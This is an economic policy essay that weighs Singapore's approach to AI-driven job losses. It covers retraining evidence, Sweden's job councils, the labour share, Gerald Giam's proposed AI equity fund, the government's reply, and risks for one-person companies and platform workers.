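Ministers have addressed the same concern in answers to others. In August the manpower ministry told Parliament, in its *Written Answer to PQ on Effectiveness of SkillsFuture programmes* (2026), that it uses job placement rates when deciding whether to keep funding career transition courses. Human Resources Online reported that Dinesh Vasu Dash, a minister of state, said the government was shifting its focus towards making sure that training leads to better jobs and higher wages. Ministers therefore accept part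 of Giam's point. But placement rates can mislead, because a course that admits people who would easily find work anyway will score well even if it teaches them little.

### Early help after a layoff

The same difficulty affects Tharman's favourite foreign example, Sweden. Tharman (2025), in *Debate on the Global Economy*, said that 90% of displaced workers there are back in a job within a year. He said there was nothing magical about the method. Employers talk to training institutions, and advisers find jobs that need skills similar to those workers already have. Above all, they start early. Councils run by employers and unions provide much of this help, which can begin while people are still working out their notice.

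His figure is plausible. The OECD found in *Back to Work: Sweden* (2015) that more than 80% of displaced workers had a new job within a year. But neither number measures what the help achieved. Suppose 100 workers lose their jobs, all receive help and 90 find work. If 80 would have found work anyway, the programme got 10 more people into work; if 88 would have, it got only two more. Sweden's result also depends on its economy and on how much notice employers give.

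Singapore's manpower ministry told Parliament that about 9 in 10 participants in the Career Conversion Programme stayed employed for at least 24 months. Zhang and Ng had found a similar rate, 90.3%, but the rate was 86.6% among comparable people who started new jobs without the programme, so the gain was 3.7 percentage points.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, also wants help to start early. He said in AsiaOne's *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption* (2026) that firms cutting jobs should give workers advance notice so that unions can help them retrain.

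Tharman's coal examples are also weaker evidence for retraining than he suggested. Germany closed its mines over decades, and many miners took early retirement, so new skills were only part of why Saarland avoided mass unemployment. In Mpumalanga, the South African province he praised, the Komati coal power station closed in 2022, and a national climate commission later criticised the authorities for preparing local people poorly.

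The strongest evidence for retraining comes from American programmes that prepare low-paid people for jobs in a particular sector, such as information technology or healthcare. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed them in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The organisers screened applicants, then allocated places by lottery, so those who missed out were a fair comparison group. Those offered places later earned 12% to 34% more, largely because they got into better-paid occupations.

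The programmes taught skills that many employers recognise, and the researchers suggest that firms provide too little of this training because they fear losing the workers to rivals. This supports Tharman's argument about markets well. But the programmes screened applicants, so less prepared people might gain less, and the results don't show how a highly paid bank analyst would fare after losing her job to AI.

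### What happens if the next job disappears too

Retraining can fail even when it leads to a job, because the new job can disappear too. Ford opened a car plant at Saarlouis, in Saarland, in 1970 as the region looked for work to replace coal. It stopped making cars there in November 2025, ten months after Tharman cited Saarland at Davos. Ford stopped for business reasons, not because of AI, but a bookkeeper who retrains as a data analyst faces a similar risk if AI becomes able to do that job as well.

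Tharman said in January 2026 that governments should focus on building broad capabilities, even if they cannot predict the future or match supply exactly with demand. "If we build up people's capabilities, something works out", he said.

That advice is sensible for schools, which prepare people for 40 years of work, but less convincing for a 45-year-old who needs a job soon. The American programmes succeeded by training people for particular jobs employers wanted to fill, and Tharman himself wants workers to have better information about which skills are in demand. None of the evaluations tested whether training helps people cope with a second job loss. SkillsFuture would offer limited help in that situation, since a bookkeeper who had used up her 24 months of training allowance could not claim it again.

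## Whether workers or owners of capital gain from AI

Suppose an accounting firm produces output worth 100 a year and pays 60 of it in wages. After it adopts AI, output rises to 120 and wages to 66. Its workers earn 10% more, but their share of output, called the labour share, falls from 60% to 55%. The rest of the output, most of which goes to the firm's owners, grows by 35%, from 40 to 54.

These totals don't show how pay is split among the workers. If junior and senior staff each earned 30 before, the seniors might now earn 42 and the juniors 24. Training the juniors could narrow that gap without changing the labour share of 55%. A bonus paid in proportion to salary could bring the labour share back to 60% and still leave the juniors earning less than they did before AI.

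Output here means the firm's sales minus what it buys from other businesses, including its AI subscription. The subscription fee becomes income for the AI company, which may pay out much less of it in wages. So the labour share can stay the same at every accounting firm and still fall across the world economy. If the AI company is American, its profits count in American national income, not Singapore's.

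### What Tharman has said about sharing the gains

In his January 2026 interview at Davos, Tharman said he wanted the gains from AI to be "distributed up and down the workforce". He called this a challenge for every country and said it was "not obvious that we are going to succeed". He was talking about how the gains are spread among workers, and did not say how they should be divided between workers and shareholders.

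He had taken the same approach two years earlier. Tharman (2023), in *Transcript of Fireside Chat with President Tharman Shanmugaratnam at Singapore Fintech Festival*, said that societies must address the "distributional consequences" of AI. He thought AI might have an equalising effect, because earlier automation mostly replaced routine work, while AI takes over tasks done by better-educated and better-paid people. Jobs that depend on teamwork and human contact, such as nursing, might then gain in status and pay. But the pay gap between bookkeepers and nurses can also narrow because bookkeepers earn less, without nurses earning more.

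In *Governing AI*, a speech at the Asia Tech conference in Singapore, Tharman (2025) came closer to addressing how the gains from AI are divided between workers and owners. He imagined a firm that uses AI to produce the same output with half the workers. Its labour productivity doubles, but if the displaced workers stay unemployed, society produces no more per member of its workforce than before. He concluded that governments, firms and training institutions must help those workers into good jobs elsewhere.

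At the accounting firm, the same change would cut wages from 60 to 30 if pay per worker stayed constant. The labour share would halve, and the owners would keep the difference, less the cost of the AI. Tharman did not make this calculation. He warned in the speech of a conflict between the leading AI companies and society, but he meant that their race for more powerful models puts speed ahead of safety. In the speech, the 2023 conversation and the January interview, he did not forecast the labour share or propose a tax on capital or AI.

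Panellists at the Bangkok meetings in October 2026 called for action on education, taxes and access to AI, according to a summary attached to Tham's article, which doesn't identify who raised taxes. AsiaOne's account of Tharman's remarks includes no tax proposal. Ajay Banga of the World Bank made the panel's clearest statement about capital. He called private capital the creator of jobs and said the private sector provides 75% to 85% of jobs in every country, according to ThaiPublica's *“Small AI” เปิดโอกาสประเทศกำลังพัฒนา* (2026). Capital's role in creating jobs is a reason to want investment to pay well, but it doesn't settle how much of the return workers should get.

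### The labour share so far

Workers' share of income was falling long before ChatGPT. The International Labour Organization estimated in *World Employment and Social Outlook: September 2024 Update* (2024) that workers received about 52% of global income, 1.6 percentage points less than in 2004. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put their share in American businesses outside farming at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. AI may have contributed to the latest fall, but the American share had been dropping since about 2000, and economists had already offered other explanations, including cheaper machinery and the growth of very profitable companies that employ few people for their size.

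Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini tried to isolate the effect of AI in *AI Innovation and the Labor Share in European Regions* (2025). They used data going back to 2000 and found that when a region's AI innovation doubled, its labour share fell by 0.5% to 1.6%. With an average share of 52%, that is a fall of less than one percentage point. High- and medium-skilled workers lost most, mainly through lower pay. The effect is small, but most of the data come from before firms had language models, and the study measured where people developed AI, which is often not where firms use it.

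In Singapore, employees receive roughly 40% of GDP, according to the Department of Statistics' national accounts. This is low for a rich country, although it isn't directly comparable with the American figure, which leaves out government and includes an estimate for the self-employed. Singapore has many capital-intensive industries, such as chipmaking and chemicals, and many multinationals that earn large profits there. The share was already low before generative AI, so its level isn't evidence of AI's effect. With a low share, a policy of sharing growth through wages starts from a smaller part of the economy than in most rich countries.

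### Whether better skills can protect workers' share

Training is Tharman's main remedy, and it can raise wages without raising the labour share. After adopting AI, the accounting firm has output of 120 and pays wages of 66. If a course makes every worker 10% more productive, and the firm adds 10% more equipment and software so that they can use their new skills fully, output rises to 132 and wages to 72.6. The workers are better off, but their share of output is still 55%.

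In the standard economic model, this is roughly what happens in a small open economy like Singapore's. More skilled workers make investment there more profitable, so capital flows in from abroad until returns fall back to what investors can get elsewhere. By then capital has grown in line with skills, and the division of income is back where it started.

If the extra capital doesn't arrive, the effect on the labour share depends on how easily machines can replace workers. When they can do so easily, a more skilled workforce takes back some of the work from machines and the labour share rises. When machines and workers mostly complement each other, skilled labour becomes plentiful relative to machines. Workers' pay usually still rises, but output rises faster, so their share falls.

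In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo describe how labour's share of income can recover. Automation lowers the share by moving tasks from people to machines, while new tasks that people do better raise it again. A bookkeeper might, for example, start checking the decisions of her clients' AI systems, a service nobody bought before. Training can prepare her for that work, but it cannot ensure that enough such tasks appear or that AI won't soon learn them too. There is therefore a much stronger case that training can raise pay than that it can protect labour's share. Protecting that share would take a change in who owns capital, how governments tax it or how much bargaining power workers have.

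### Tharman's fiscal views

Tharman (2025), in *Transcript of the Miriam Pozen Prize Lecture*, explained in detail how he thinks governments should tax and spend. The lecture, given at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in December 2025, was about rich countries' debts. He spent one paragraph on AI and did not present the rest of the lecture as a plan for sharing AI's gains.

Tharman said that the debts of the G7 countries average about 120% of GDP, and that ageing, climate change and defence will add to their costs. He thought governments would very likely have to adjust both taxes and spending. To keep public support, he wanted them to put public goods, such as schools, healthcare, transport and institutes for lifelong learning, ahead of individual benefits. Everyone can use these services, and people on low and middle incomes gain most from them.

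He also wanted governments to focus more on economic insecurity than on inequality. People would pay into a common pool, which would support those who faced a large hospital bill or outlived their savings. He wanted governments to relieve worries about insecure jobs too. He still considered transfers to the poor necessary, and described how Singapore tops up the pay and retirement savings of low-paid workers.

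He thought it "reckless" to count on AI to fix the debt problem. Even if AI raises productivity, incomes tend to rise with it, and much public spending on pensions and healthcare rises with incomes. Interest rates may rise too.

The part of Tharman's warning about incomes depends on workers keeping their share of output. Suppose a government taxes wages at 30% and other income at 15%. If output at the accounting firm rises by 20% and wages keep pace, tax revenue and wage-linked spending both rise by 20%, and the budget is no easier to balance. If wages rise by only 10%, to 66, revenue rises by about 16% and wage-linked spending by 10%. So AI would help the budget most when workers got less of the gain, but the government would then be under pressure to spend the improvement on them. Tharman's warning is sensible for a finance minister who hopes workers will share fully in AI's gains, but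 the warning is less secure if they don't.

Singapore has an unusual advantage because the state owns a lot of capital. Tharman said investment income from the reserves provides 18% to 19% of government revenue, under rules that require enough reinvestment for the reserves to last in perpetuity. If AI raises profits around the world, the reserves can gain even when local wages don't. Citizens benefit through public spending, but they have little direct stake through their pensions because the state pools retirement savings and bears the investment risk. This protects savers from a crash in AI shares, but they also don't directly collect the gains from a boom.

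### Giam's fund and the government's reply

Gerald Giam's National AI Equity Fund would give citizens a more visible claim on those gains. He proposed it in Parliament on May 6, 2026, during a debate on a motion calling for an AI transition without jobless growth. Nearly half the money would go to the wage subsidies and workplace training already described, and the rest to an annual payout. Giam estimated these yearly amounts:

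| Part of the fund | Cost | Money raised |
|---|---|---|
| $500 for every adult citizen | $1.5 billion | |
| Wage subsidies and workplace training | $1.42 billion | |
| Two more percentage points of tax on firms with profits above $100 million | | $1.5 billion |
| Raising the share of investment returns available to the budget from 50% to 52.5% | | $1.45 billion |

The payout is less than 1% of a year's pay for someone who earns $5,000 a month, so it would barely help a worker who lost her job. Giam called it "modest by design". He wanted citizens to have a right to the money, unlike existing shopping vouchers, which depend on what the government decides to give each time. The amount would rise with the fund's income.

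His tax applies to large profits whatever their source, so a highly profitable bank that hardly used AI would pay it, while an AI company with profits of $50 million would not. Officials would not have to work out which profits came from AI, and the tax would not make AI more expensive to use. An alternative raised at the IMF meetings was a tax on chips, computing power or AI services. This could slow the replacement of workers, but would also delay gains in productivity and wages, according to bangkokbiznews' *IMF ถกภาษีเอไอ หวั่นแรงงานถูกแทนที่ทำรายได้รัฐหด กำไรบิ๊กเทคกระจุกตัวไม่กี่ประเทศ* (2026).

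The investment returns would draw on profits that Singapore can't tax. Giam pointed out that the country's two state investors, GIC and Temasek, have put money into AI companies such as Anthropic. But less money would stay in the reserves for future generations. The 50% limit is also in the constitution, added by Parliament in 2008 when Tharman was finance minister. His MIT lecture came five months before Giam's speech, so it wasn't a judgment on the fund, but his preference for public goods over individual benefits fits the fund's training half better than its payout.

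Tan See Leng, then the manpower minister, rejected the payout in *Response Speech at Motion*. He called it a "settlement" that treated mass displacement as inevitable, and said redistribution was not enough if workers were shut out of the economy. He argued that any surplus from AI would do more good if it paid for training, and said the government had spent over $10 billion on workforce programmes in five years.

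He is right that $500 is no substitute for a job. But he described the fund only as a payout, omitting its training half, which would spend money much as he recommended. He also did not answer Giam's case for higher corporate tax or for spending more of the investment returns.

Tan also opposed redundancy insurance, which Andre Low, another Workers' Party member, had proposed. Tan preferred the government's Jobseeker Support scheme, which combines job-search help with a temporary allowance that shrinks over time. When the scheme began in 2025, it paid up to $6,000 over six months. Tharman's lecture is closer in principle to Low's position than to Tan's, since Tharman wanted people to pool the risk of bad luck, but he did not propose redundancy insurance.

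The government accepts that markets won't share the gains from AI by themselves. Lau (2026), in *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion*, said the gains must not go only to people with "capital, advantages or access". She wanted firms to train existing staff, redesign jobs with them and try to redeploy people before cutting jobs. She said the government would not "legislate our way to good outcomes", but would ask for results for workers wherever it gave firms public money. Tan said firms using one job-redesign grant already have to support outcomes such as wage growth and staff retention.

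Such conditions can prevent some bad outcomes, but the accounting firm could probably meet them. It raised wages by 10%, possibly without dismissing anyone, yet the labour share still fell by five points. A very profitable firm can also turn down the grant.

Tan's main evidence, a ministry survey, has a similar limit. About 3 in 10 firms had adopted AI. Of those, about 6% had cut staff because of it and about 7 in 10 reported higher productivity. This is reassuring about displacement up to early 2026. To find out whether workers are sharing in the gains, the ministry would also need to compare wages and profits at the firms that became more productive.

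### One-person companies and platform workers

In Bangkok, Tharman urged governments to encourage one-person companies as another way for workers to benefit. He said AI was blurring the line between employee and entrepreneur. According to AsiaOne, he called such companies "a new form of job creation, but it's different. You have agency." The owner of a one-person company receives the profit as well as the pay for her work, so if many succeed, more people will own some capital. Lau told Parliament that a solo founder can now ship software that would have needed a hundred-person firm three years ago.

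But the owner also takes on risks that an employer used to bear. If a bookkeeper earns $5,000 a month, her employer pays another 17%, or $850, into the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. If she starts her own business, she has to make $5,850 a month after expenses to be as well off, before counting paid holidays and sick leave. When a big client leaves, she bears the loss. Her rivals can buy the same AI, and if they compete by cutting their fees, most of the gain will go to their clients.

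The shared computing power and professional services that Tharman praised in Zhejiang make a company cheaper to start, but they do not protect an owner whose company fails. At MIT he had criticised pension reforms that moved investment risk onto individuals, because most ordinary people manage it badly. The same reasoning supports some pooled protection for self-employed people, but he did not make that argument in the lecture.

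Singapore has moved some risk back to companies in ride-hailing and delivery. Since January 2025, platforms in these two industries have had to insure their workers against injury on the same terms as employees. They must also pay retirement contributions for workers born in 1995 or later, and for older ones who choose to join. The law doesn't cover other kinds of work, such as that of a bookkeeper who runs her own company.

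It also does not protect drivers from losing work to driverless cars. When a driverless car takes over a route, the driver's share of the fare goes to whoever owns the car and its software. Tan said that the manpower and transport ministries were working with unions and employers on ways for drivers to move into other jobs before the cars arrive. A new job may replace a driver's wages, but it does not give the driver a share of the income from the cars.
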